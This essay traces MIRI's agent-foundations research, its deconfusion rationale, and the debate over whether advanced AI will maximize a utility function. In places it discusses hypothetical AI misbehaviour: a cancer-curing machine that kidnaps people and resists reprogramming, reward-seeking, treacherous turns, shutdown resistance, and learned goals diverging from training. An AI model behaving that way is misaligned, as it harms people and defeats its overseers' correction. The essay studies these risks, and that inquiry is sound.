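In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They didn't think testing alone could show that a system is aligned. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If Bird and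 Layzell had run the search in a simulation without radio waves, it would not have found this solution, and they would not have learned that it was possible.

So Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a formal understanding, which for them meant knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve and why this particular system should solve it. The second part has to wait until somebody has a practical design, and most of the agenda is about the first.

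In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein treat the utility function as the part that looks easy. They argue that it isn't enough to write down some preferences as a utility function and calculate the expected utility of running a given agent, because this leaves open which possible worlds to average over and with what probabilities, how to tell from a model of the world how well the agent has done, and what would happen if a program took an action that, being the program it is, it will never take.

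That last question matters when an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, so defecting looks better by 1 whatever the copy does. But the copy runs the same program and will make the same move, so either both get 2 or both get 1. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that makes the same move only 98 percent of the time. If the agent treats its own move as evidence about the opponent's, the expected payoff is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 for cooperating and 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04 for defecting. Nobody had a satisfactory general rule for when an agent should reason this way. People can therefore agree on the payoffs, and thus the utility function, without knowing what the agent should do.

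Another topic, logical uncertainty, concerns reasoners that can't work out all the consequences of what they know. Someone may know every part of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its hypotheses.

Soares and Fallenstein stated the convenience reading outright in 2014. They said that a theory of reliable decision-making would be worth having "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented", because it would help people design and evaluate practical methods. But their design goals also included an architecture that would reliably and autonomously pursue a set of objectives, and they thought an ideal decision theory might give real agents a procedure to approximate. They did not expect programmers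 to write the objectives out in full, so the agent would have to learn what its operators wanted.

### A computer the size of Jupiter

In *MIRI's Approach* (July 2015), Soares explained how MIRI chose its problems. The researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and some robotic factories, whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Computing power is no obstacle and there is no moral question to settle, but he says nobody knows how to write the program.

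People know how to solve some other problems by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would get very good at answering, because it needs only the score each hypothesis predicts, not an understanding of how the hypothesis produces it.

The box has to be indestructible for the same reason that AIXI's reward button would have to be out of its reach.

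If a supervisor rewarded the machine for making diamonds, the programmers wouldn't have to identify diamond in the machine's hypotheses. But the machine would then pursue the reward rather than the diamonds.

To pursue diamond itself, the machine must look inside each predicted future and count the diamond there. An arbitrary program has no labelled atoms to count, just as it has no labelled floors. Even if the atoms were labelled, the machine might learn more physics and replace them in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. "Carbon atom" would then no longer refer to any basic item in the model. People somehow keep track of rocks and other people even after learning what these are made of. Soares wanted to know what sort of data structure would let a machine do the same.

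The simplification removes limits on computing and disagreements about values, but leaves a problem about representing the world. The example assumes an agent that ranks futures by how much diamond they contain. Soares admits in a footnote that a real agent wouldn't separate modeling, predicting and ranking so cleanly, but adds that a system that does nothing like them "will have a hard time steering the future". This is a claim about capable AI, so even this simplified example is not purely a modeling convenience.

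Soares compares the method to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. It would follow every line of play to the end of the game and then work backwards, choosing the best move for whichever player's turn it was. This search is far too large to run. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion about 46 years later, relied on shortcuts and estimates, but its designers still needed Shannon's ideas of game trees and backtracking. Soares writes that the point of a formal understanding is to find such concepts, "not to run the resulting algorithms".

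Shannon's ideal player was useful to Deep Blue's designers because Deep Blue also searched a tree. It would have been much less useful for a program that chose its moves by a trained evaluation of the position, without looking ahead. Soares claims that work on MIRI's problems will prove useful whatever architecture future AI has, and acknowledges that this is the controversial part of his argument. In support, he mentions Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability, as well as Shannon. These are all successes, so they don't show how often theory developed this far in advance turns out to be useless.

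### Deconfusion and the rocket

By November 2018, the approach was called deconfusion, which Nate Soares defined as making people able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". One of his examples is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. The mathematician Georg Cantor's concepts resolve this puzzle. Two collections have the same size if we can pair off their members exactly. If we add eight objects to the whole numbers, we can pair the new objects with 0 to 7 and each old number n with n + 8, so the size hasn't changed. For the same reason, "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer, and the step to 8 = 0 fails. A student can learn this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor.

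Soares thought AI researchers were still confused about some equally basic matters. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, reasons about a board and not the whole world, which is partly why nobody needs to fear that it will take over, however large its computer. But Soares couldn't say exactly what it takes to reason about the whole world. Ancient hunter-gatherers managed it even though they knew no physics and believed the forest was full of spirits.

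The update also says that the solutions from MIRI's work on agents embedded in their environments are meant to give future developers an unobstructed view of the problem, rather than to "directly tell us how to build well-aligned AGI systems". Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) illustrates this with a world in which people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Its rocket researchers study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, although nobody means to launch a rocket that way.

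In our world, the cannonball is a very good problem. A falling object drops about 5 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by about 5 metres over 8 kilometres. If there were no air, a ball fired level at 8 kilometres per second would keep falling without getting closer to the ground. Satellites stay up for the same reason, although they aren't launched from cannons.

MIRI still wanted to influence how people build AI. In the same update, Soares announced research into new foundations for optimization, designed for transparency from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent (the standard method for training neural networks). Soares expected that an AI built on principles like those of 2018 would be too opaque to align. That is a substantive commitment about design, but it is a commitment to transparency, which an AI could have with or without an explicit utility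 function.

It is also hard to tell whether deconfusion has succeeded. Soares concedes that, for now, people have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding lets them do.

### Four arguments for the same research

Rice and Manheim (2022) separate four arguments for this kind of work in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. "Highly reliable agent design" was the agenda's name for research on agents whose reasoning people can rely on. The arguments differ on whether real AI has to resemble MIRI's models.

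| Argument | What the research would provide | Must real AI resemble the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a precise theory | Only enough for the concepts to apply |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up | At least one AI must, because people would build it to fit |
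| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced AI will do | Yes, even an AI built by people who ignored the theory |

Suppose the theory describes expected utility maximizers. It could be used for precise specification if the designers of one AI gave that AI a utility function and made sure it acted accordingly. But for the theory to be useful for prediction, even a neural network trained by people who had never heard of the theory would have to act much as it says. The predictions could be wrong if the network only loosely maximized anything.

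MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. In a 2018 statement collected by Rice and Manheim, Demski denies that there is "a true decision theory out there in the world" and gives confusion as the reason for working on the subject. Demski later expected people to eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, which is closer to precise specification. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did argue for it, and some critics seem to have attributed the same aim to MIRI.

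One of these critics was Daniel Dewey of the funder Open Philanthropy, who objected in 2017 that AIXI was very close to MIRI's research but didn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. This objection is serious if the formal work was meant for precise specification or prediction. It is weaker if the work was meant for deconfusion, because a model can reduce confusion without being usable in a real system.

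Deconfusion has its own weaknesses. Rohin Shah argues that imprecise theories don't support long chains of inference, and several steps lie between a clearer idea of agency and a safe AI. If there are four steps and each has a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 24 percent. Other researchers point out that safety work on machine learning also produces clearer concepts. This bears on deconfusion as Rice and Manheim define it, because their definition includes the claim that there is no hope of aligning advanced AI without it. One can easily believe that MIRI's models clarified something without accepting that claim.

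### Did the explanation come afterwards?

This position is older than the word "deconfusion", so MIRI did not adopt it in 2018 to give old work a new purpose after neural networks had overtaken it. In November 2013, MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* described the tiling draft as turning toy versions of a philosophical problem into mathematics "to enable further insight via formal analysis". It explicitly did not claim that anyone had solved even these small pieces. The 2014 agenda and Soares's 2015 post take the same position. The rocket analogy also predates the dialogue, since *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* used "rocket alignment" to explain MIRI's focus in 2015. In a 2016 passage that Rice and Manheim quote, Yudkowsky says that the main benefit comes from posing problems clearly, and that the complicated parts of a solution "will not carry over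 to real AIs later".

Even the talk of confusion is older. In 2015, Soares replied to a critic that gaps in the theory "highlight places where we're still confused". *Unbounded analysis*, an undated essay on why one should first solve problems assuming unlimited computing power, argues that anyone who can't state a program that would work in principle is in some sense confused about the problem. Demski, commenting on *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), attributes an essay on this method to Yudkowsky and calls it the standard reference.

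MIRI's ambition changed somewhat. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein hoped for a full description of the problem, under the heading "Highly Reliable Agent Designs". In the 2018 update, the goal was enough clarity to avoid talking nonsense. The words "designs" and "architecture" in the agenda gave readers some reason to think that MIRI was planning a machine. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) also contrasted the easiest route to general AI, probably a "massive kluge", with what one would build from the ground up for safety.

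MIRI didn't explain the purpose of its formal work very well either. One LessWrong reader said they understood only after reading the rocket dialogue that MIRI studied tiling agents to expose confusions, and not because it expected AI systems to fail in those particular ways. Another reader already knew this, but had learned it from comments in unrelated threads.

### Did unlimited computing power point the wrong way?

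On LessWrong in 2015, Jacob Cannell objected that a computer the size of Jupiter might make the diamond problem harder. With that much computing power, he argued, one naturally tries to model the distant future in full. If each step can go ten ways, ten steps give ten billion futures, and someone has to define a utility function that can evaluate them all. Children start with a small model of the world and simple preferences, and the two grow together. Cannell thought AI researchers should start there too.

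Soares replied that one can always leave the extra computing power unused, so it can't make a problem harder. Kaj Sotala answered that assuming it might still direct attention to the wrong problems. AIXI has enough computing power to use a single model that describes the world at the most fundamental level, so people who think about AIXI worry about what happens to a goal defined in terms of carbon atoms if carbon atoms disappear from that model. An agent with limited resources would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the precision justified the extra computation. It would need a reliable way to match "carbon atom" in a coarse model with the right pattern in a finer one, but it would have no single true model from which its goal could vanish. Sotala expected AI developers to solve the matching problem anyway, since any general AI would need a solution. If he was right,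 the problem didn't meet one of MIRI's own criteria, which was that ordinary AI research be unlikely to solve it.

The objection is strong against the diamond example but weaker against the rest of the agenda. Logical uncertainty and the problem of trusting a smarter successor arise only for reasoners with limited computing power.

 

Cannell also argued that once exact solutions are out of reach, there are endless possible approximations, and the most interesting are often too complex to analyse formally. Soares answered with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from databases of logical statements with many improvised rules. Judea Pearl and others later developed a better approach, probabilistic graphical models, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, with rules for updating them all consistently. Before that, the builders of expert systems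 could have said that the world was too messy for anything better than their own methods.

Improvised rules can go wrong even in a small example. Suppose rain and a running sprinkler each have a probability of 0.2, independently, and either one makes the grass wet. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain drops back to 0.2, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. A system that chains the rules "sprinkler, so wet grass" and "wet grass, so probably rain" would treat the sprinkler as evidence of rain. A graphical model gets this right, and it is useful even without exact knowledge of the world. Soares believed AI theory still lacked other tools as important as this.

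Cannell replied that graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Improvised systems had dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. The networks are more complex than those systems, but training produces the complexity automatically.

Soares had asked how a programmer from the future would explain the way an AI builds its picture of the world. Soares expected an explanation of the algorithm, but wondered whether Cannell expected to hear that it was "just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The second answer is much closer to how developers build today's leading systems, so Cannell was right about where capable AI would come from. This doesn't refute Soares's case for theory, which began from the danger of building powerful systems without understanding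 why they work.

Cannell proposed replacing theory with safety tests on populations of childlike AIs, propagating the safest designs as they became more capable. Another commenter objected that such tests could miss a treacherous turn.

### "We are confused about agency"

More recently, *We are confused about agency*, a LessWrong post by someone deeply engaged in agent foundations, has questioned whether the confusion exists. It says the phrase in its title has become a sign of membership in the research culture around MIRI, and that people use it to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is ready. The post's author puts the probability that "confused" is simply the wrong description at about 65 percent. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Agency may be like biological life, which has some general principles and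 many different mechanisms, but no single elegant theory.

The author accepts that people are confused about some narrower questions, including what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, but thinks a general theory might not help much with safety, because even agents built from theory, such as approximations of AIXI, tend to become opaque as they run. On this view, people need to be less confused about the particular agent they are dealing with.

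One respondent compares the situation to biology before Darwin, when naturalists also had a large literature but lacked the most important idea. Another says that the confusion lies in expected utility maximization itself, and that its anomalies suggest a much better theory has yet to be found. The author answers that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents and that there may be no clean theory for limited ones. If the second respondent is right, successful deconfusion would end by replacing the utility function, whereas on the author's view it will remain useful for describing ideal agents while researchers use various other models for real ones.

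## What kind of AI did these authors expect?

A researcher can study a simple model to clear up confusion and still expect real AI to resemble it. So we can't infer from MIRI's stated purpose for its formal work what its staff thought advanced AI would be like, or what they hoped somebody would build. They wrote about both elsewhere, and critics can quote many passages from that writing.

### Omohundro's forecast

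The most definite forecast came from outside MIRI. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will clarify their goals and "represent them as economic utility functions". Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was itself working on AI of this kind. He explains the reasoning in two talks, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It goes roughly like this:

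1. An AI with almost any goal gains from improving itself, because a better algorithm helps it at every later step.
2. Self-improvement is also risky. If a change slightly alters the AI's goal, the AI will work against its present goal from then on.
3. The programmers may have left the goal implicit, buried somewhere in a complicated algorithm. To make sure that its later versions serve the goal, the AI first has to work out what the goal is.
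4. Realistic goals conflict, so the AI has to weigh them against each other, which a utility function does with numbers.
5. An AI with inconsistent preferences wastes resources by its own standards. It will look for such weaknesses and remove them until it behaves like an expected utility maximizer.
6. Any change to the utility function would change everything the AI does later, so the AI will keep the function in an explicit form and guard it.

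The weighing in step 4 can change what the AI does. Suppose a robot wants to win at both chess and checkers, and an hour's play gives it a 40 percent chance of a win at chess or a 90 percent chance at checkers. If a chess win is worth 3 and a checkers win 1, an hour of chess is worth 1.2 and an hour of checkers 0.9, so the robot plays chess. If a chess win is worth only 2, an hour of chess is worth 0.8, so it plays checkers. The robot can't choose between the games until something sets the value of a chess win relative to a checkers win.

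Omohundro thought this pressure would be much stronger on AI than on animals. He remembers a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, every day for a month. Evolution would remove that weakness only if many birds lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI could find the same sort of flaw by examining its own design, before any situation exposed it. Omohundro therefore expected economic theory to describe AI much better than it describes people, whether the AI began as a neural network, an evolved program or a theorem prover.

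A LessWrong commenter defends him by pointing out that he doesn't assume the AI has a utility function, only that it can understand why acting as if it had one would be useful. The argument does start from that assumption, but it concludes that the AI will have an explicit utility function, and its last step is the weakest. Removing inconsistencies gives the AI at most an as-if utility function. To reach an explicit one, we must also assume that writing the goal down is the best way to preserve it. An AI might instead copy the relevant part of its code unchanged into each new version, without turning it into a formula.

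Omohundro also starts by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal, and he allows that removing every irrationality may take too many resources. Still, he forecasts that self-improvement will eventually produce AI with an explicit utility function, though he says the first version may look quite different.

He was speaking for himself, though he gave the 2007 talk at a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name, and Armstrong relied on his paper when proposing utility indifference. We have to look at the writing of MIRI's own staff to find out what they expected.

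### How MIRI's staff described advanced AI

The text that best supports the critics is a footnote in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Luke Muehlhauser was MIRI's executive director at the time. The paper discusses a proposal to program an AI's goal system to want what we want before the AI becomes too powerful to control. In the footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm explain that by "goal system" they mean "a future AI goal architecture realized by a utility function", one that assigns value to states of affairs. They do not mean the reinforcement learning agents of the day, which they say might take over their own reward and might never become superintelligent, because such agents don't model themselves and so can't protect their hardware.

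The rest of the chapter fits that description, going through what would happen if people programmed various moral theories into an extremely capable machine. If its final goal were to minimize human suffering, it would find a painless way to kill everyone, since people who don't exist can't suffer. If it were to satisfy as many desires as possible, the machine might rewire people so that all they wanted was to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm compare the machine to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and follows its instructions to the letter.

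The authors call the genie a thought experiment. The footnote is separate from it, because it describes the sort of AI the chapter is about. It supports reading the utility function as a design goal, since the proposal is that somebody should program the goal system. It also reads somewhat like a forecast, because it refers to an advanced AI's goal system in general and mentions no alternative to a utility function.

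Soares set out the premises of MIRI's mission in *Four Background Claims* (2015). He writes that computers do exactly what people program them to do, however intelligent they are. His example is a very intelligent machine programmed to carry out plans that it predicts will lead to a cure for cancer. The shortest plan it finds may involve kidnapping people for experiments, and it may resist attempts to change its program, because those would slow it down.

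*We cannot directly choose an AGI's utility function*, a LessWrong post, quotes this passage and one from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he writes that it would be easier to create an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi, than one with humanlike values. The post objects that neither author explains how to do this. A program that prints the digits of pi is easy to write, but it isn't intelligent and has no goals. No machine instruction means "carry out the plans that you predict will cure cancer".

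Reinforcement learning widens the gap, because a trained agent may pursue something that correlated with its reward during training rather than the reward itself. Programmers who add an internal reward for discovering new things, because external rewards are too rare to learn from, may create further unintended goals. The post warns that beginners may read passages like Soares's and conclude that alignment mostly consists of choosing the right utility function.

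This is a fair criticism of how MIRI explained itself, but weaker evidence of what Soares believed. "If you program" doesn't imply that anyone can, and he wrote in *MIRI's Approach* the same month that nobody knew how to program a machine to make diamonds, even with unlimited computing power. The cancer example works best as a simple case showing that even a machine that did exactly what its programmers told it to do would be dangerous.

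The post's author also agrees with more of the forecast than the post's title suggests, expecting AI to start out with conflicting goals and biases and to settle on a utility function only after several rounds of modifying itself. That is close to Omohundro's view. But the author denies that the programmers get to pick the function. One commenter calls this uncontroversial among experts. Another thinks people could pick it if they had an accurate and readable model of the world. They would find the part of the model that represents sand, for example, and score futures by how much sand they contain. A third asks what happens if the programmers are slightly wrong about how sand behaves, since they might then fail to recognize it in the model.

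### The enchanted broom

Soares gave critics a more concrete example in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the place. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program Mickey wrote. The program looks through the available actions, uses a scoring function to estimate the expected score of each, and outputs one that scores relatively high. Soares calls this "sorta argmax" because no real program has time to check every action to find the highest score.

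Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the broom is 99.9 percent sure that the cauldron is full, since there might be a leak. If one more bucket raises the probability to 99.95 percent, the expected score goes up by 0.0005. The score has no penalty for flooding, so the broom fetches the bucket. If Mickey had included a penalty of 0.2 for flooding, and the bucket had a 1 percent chance of causing a flood, the expected penalty would be 0.002 and the broom would stop, though he would have to think of every such penalty in advance.

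The broom is an expected utility maximizer with an explicit utility function, apart from the "sorta", and Soares calls it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. But he also says that in practice people will need to build systems that learn our values over time, because our values are too complicated to code by hand. So he didn't expect programmers to write the scoring function themselves.

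A footnote to *MIRI's Approach* gives the general claim behind the program, that a system needs to do something like modeling, predicting and ranking to steer the future well. As a forecast, this goes further than saying that an observer could describe the AI's behaviour with a utility function, because it concerns what happens inside the AI. But it doesn't require the AI to calculate expected utilities, which would take a measure of how much better one future is than another as well as a ranking. The claim would still be correct if the AI's ranking were spread through a neural network, changed as the AI learned, or differed from one situation to the next.

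### The critics

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive psychology, made the broadest accusation. He wrote that for Yudkowsky and almost everyone else at MIRI, AI had to be about mathematics, and that without utility functions "that entire paradigm collapses". He thought too much depended on utility functions for anyone there to treat the question as open. When he presented a different approach at a 2006 workshop, he recalls, people from MIRI interrupted him with rude questions and loud laughter.

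One reply is that Loosemore conflated the belief that AI will be mathematical with the belief that people should look for a mathematical way to build it safely. Someone can hold the second belief because they think highly unmathematical methods might produce capable AI, probably with disastrous results. Another reply is that Soares had considered moving beyond utility functions. In one discussion, he listed possible reasons to do so and gave about a 15 percent chance that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory "won't cut it". But giving the theory an 85 percent chance of being adequate is still a commitment, even if the number doesn't show whether he meant adequate as a standard for AI or as a description of it.

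The most useful contribution to that discussion attributes the problem more to the ambiguity of "utility function" than to the people using the term. Defenders can say that utility functions are everywhere because they use a broad definition, under which almost any agent has one. The usual conclusions about dangers and safety measures depend on a much narrower definition, under which somebody has written the function into the code, or it never changes, or it describes the goal in detail. This explanation fits the texts better than Loosemore's charge of dogmatism. A reader who sees a utility function in a theorem about consistent preferences, and then another in Mickey's program, can easily miss that only the second is something a person wrote into the code.

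In 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist criticized a looser version of the forecast that doesn't mention programmers. According to nostalgebraist, people who write about alignment take for granted that an advanced AI will have a single, unchanging final goal and an outermost layer that directs all its abilities towards that goal. Humans have impressive abilities without any obvious layer of this kind, and what they want changes over their lives. If the same is possible for AI, an AI could plan and predict very well without being organized around one utility function.

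A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum asks why people at MIRI, such as Bensinger, still treat expected utility maximizers as the standard case of a dangerous AI. The contributor argues that reinforcement learning, like evolution, may produce agents with context-dependent values rather than utility maximizers. A highly capable maximizer might have to be designed deliberately, and nobody can even design an image classifier by hand. The contributor still regards AI as a threat to human existence, but thinks talk of maximizers distracts from the real danger, since an AI, like a person, can pursue goals and seek power without maximizing any simple utility function.

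Another critic objects that most of *Superintelligence* describes an AI that has its goals from the moment it is switched on and pursues them ruthlessly. If the AI's goals are instead still forming at that point, its makers have a chance to influence them as it learns.

A defender answered that the arguments were always about systems that can reshape the world on their own initiative as people can, only better, and not about AI systems in general. In the defender's view, any such system will be close to an ideal agent, AI companies are trying to build one, and present models that don't behave like ideal agents just aren't there yet. The defender is right that an argument about where AI development ends can hold even if the systems built along the way don't fit it. But the answer also means that no existing system can count as evidence against the forecast. To make the forecast testable, somebody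 would have to say how capable an AI must be before it should start to resemble a maximizer.

### A kluge, or something built for safety

In October 2013, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (written up in MIRI 2014). Muehlhauser expected the easiest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge", an improvised patchwork of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms. He had published the footnote about a goal architecture realized by a utility function a year earlier, but here he was describing what he expected other people to build.

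He compared the safer alternative to autopilot software. Its engineers need guarantees about how the software behaves, he said, so they use a very different architecture from the one they would choose if they only wanted to solve the problem with the least effort. The 2012 footnote and the 2013 remark are compatible if the footnote describes the AI that Muehlhauser and Helm wanted somebody to program, and the kluge is what Muehlhauser expected if nobody made that effort. The 2013 remark is therefore evidence against reading the utility function as a forecast about the first general AI, but not against reading it as a design goal.

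Yudkowsky had little hope of approaching some random AI project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its system safe. He thought the project would have to care unusually strongly about safety and build for it from the beginning. He summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it", though he added that the work didn't necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement.

Amodei asked whether a vision system from Google, made of neural networks that nobody fully understood, could be part of a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that if the system used a reasonably well-understood learning algorithm and only formed beliefs about what was in front of it, without making decisions. He was much more nervous about methods that try many policies in simulation and keep whichever works best, especially if the policies could change the AI's own code, because those methods break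 down the division between working out what is true and choosing what to do. He thought developers could take individual parts out of a big conglomerate AI and reuse them, but probably couldn't fit a safe architecture over the whole system afterwards.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention a utility function in his answer, but he does want the separation of beliefs and preferences that goes with one. The formula for expected utility keeps probabilities and utilities apart, and Omohundro stressed that a rational agent represents its beliefs and preferences separately and uses them in different ways. So Yudkowsky's 2013 design goal favored some architectures over others. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcing whatever worked, which is close to the method that worried him.

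Steinhardt doubted that minds need such a layout. He said that hardly any decision in the brain comes from a single place, and that the rest of the brain keeps working if one part is removed. He took this as evidence that a system without a small central core could be robust. Yudkowsky replied that brains are robust against the problems they evolved with but do worse in new surroundings. He added that people can't edit their own code, while an AI that could would risk a permanent mistake with each change.

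### Goals that nobody chose

The paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, is the best-known picture of an AI with a simple goal. Arbital, a website on which Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, rejects the usual version of the story, in which a factory owner asks for more paperclips and gets far too many. In Arbital's version, the paperclip is not "an explicit goal somebody foolishly gave an AI". Instead, a hypothetical research AI fails to keep what its makers thought was its utility function, or has a badly specified rule for learning values. It ends up with a goal that may not even make sense to people, and the arrangement of matter that scores highest by that goal happens to look like a tiny paperclip.

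This shows that Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to type in a bad goal. But the story still has an AI with a utility function, which some arrangement of matter maximizes. Arbital's version is a simple case meant to show how strange an unintended goal could be. Insofar as it is also a forecast, it predicts that advanced AI will maximize something, but leaves open whether the AI will contain a function that anyone could read.

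Soares makes the same point about training in the talk that features the broom. Natural selection optimized human brains as strictly as possible for passing on genes. People still ended up valuing love, justice and good food, which used to go along with having descendants, and they use birth control. If developers apply gradient descent to a system they can't see into, Soares expects that by default it will acquire a goal that matches theirs in training but differs in some new situations. He considered the ability to open the system up and check which goal it really has to be the most important part of the alignment problem.

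The talk contains an explicit scoring function, which Mickey writes, and a prediction that trained systems will have goals nobody wrote. Soares uses the scoring function to explain why an optimizer goes to extremes, while the prediction is about real AI. He isn't committed to the scoring function as a design. On shutdown, he says researchers must either find objective functions that don't set the AI against its operators or find a way for it to achieve goals "without optimizing some objective function in the traditional sense".

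Defenders also mention the 2019 paper "Risks from Learned Optimization", which they say came mainly from people at MIRI. The paper examines how a trained system can come to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that programmers will simply give an AI its utility function. One critic who accepted this point still thought that much of MIRI's older work assumed people could get some information into an AI's values. The work on the shutdown button does assume this, because the programmers choose both utility functions.

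### Did MIRI mean to build such an agent?

People who know MIRI's work well still disagree about its design aims. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on AIXI's utility functions, contrasts two reasons for studying ideal agents. Wyeth's own reason is to model superintelligent AI and draw conclusions about safety, mainly about why particular plans would fail. Other researchers want a theory they can eventually turn into code. For example, Wyeth thinks Demski wants to implement a version of updateless decision theory. Wyeth traces this attitude to MIRI, which, as Wyeth understands it, intended to build "principled glass-box agents based on Bayesian decision theory", meaning agents whose workings people can see and understand.

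Manheim, who with Rice wrote the 2022 survey of arguments for this research, replied that this was "not just misleading, but wrong". He says MIRI did want to build reliable agents eventually, but in the way a student taking high-school physics may want to build rockets, knowing there is a lot more to learn first. MIRI's researchers were trying to find out what they didn't understand, and didn't assume that Bayesian decision theory or glass-box agents would work. In Manheim's account, they gave up largely because this work was so slow. When systems based on large language models arrived, they no longer thought they could build reliable agents in time.

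Wyeth and Manheim are each partly right. Wyeth is right that MIRI wanted more than understanding. In 2013 Yudkowsky described the mission as getting a Friendly AI built. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI sought an architecture that would reliably pursue a set of objectives, and in 2018 it was looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent. Manheim is right about Bayesian decision theory. MIRI treated decision theory as unsolved in the 2014 agenda, and Fallenstein and Soares rejected the usual expected utility framework for reasoning about smarter successors. MIRI hoped people would one day build a transparent agent, but it hadn't decided that the agent would be an expected utility maximizer.

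In a Twitter post that a LessWrong commenter quotes, Yudkowsky said that the idea of agent foundations had never been successfully communicated. He described it as "finding a coherent target to try to get into the system by any means", possibly including deep learning. This is a design goal, and it separates what an AI should pursue from how to make the AI pursue it. The second part can be done without a hand-written function.

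It is less clear what the target was. The word "coherent" suggests preferences that fit a utility function, since Yudkowsky uses it that way elsewhere, but the post doesn't say so. Based on a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2016, the commenter thought he meant targets in the world outside the computer, but wasn't certain. If the commenter is right, deep learning would be a new way of attempting the diamond problem.

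## Does it matter that no one needs to program a utility function, if capable agents must act as if they had one?

Developers can train an AI without ever writing a utility function, but the main argument for expected utility is meant to apply however the AI is built. According to that argument, an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes its own resources, so any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximized expected utility. If that is right, theorems about ideal maximizers are also predictions about advanced AI. Otherwise, anyone who applies such a theorem to a real system first has to show that the system resembles an ideal maximizer.

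### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C.

1. It pays a cent to swap C for B.
2. It pays a cent to swap B for A.
3. It pays a cent to swap A for C.

The agent has C again and is three cents poorer. After 100 rounds it has lost $3 and still has C. No utility function fits these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

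Circular preferences can waste an agent's resources even when no swindler exploits them. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would end the circling, so the argument doesn't favor a particular one.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* extends the reasoning to quantities. It considers a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives with less money. An administrator who makes no such mistakes must act as if he put a consistent price on a life (apart from complications when an option exceeds the remaining budget). But he need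 not have a price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe him equally well. Yudkowsky points this out, so the essay argues only for an as-if utility function.

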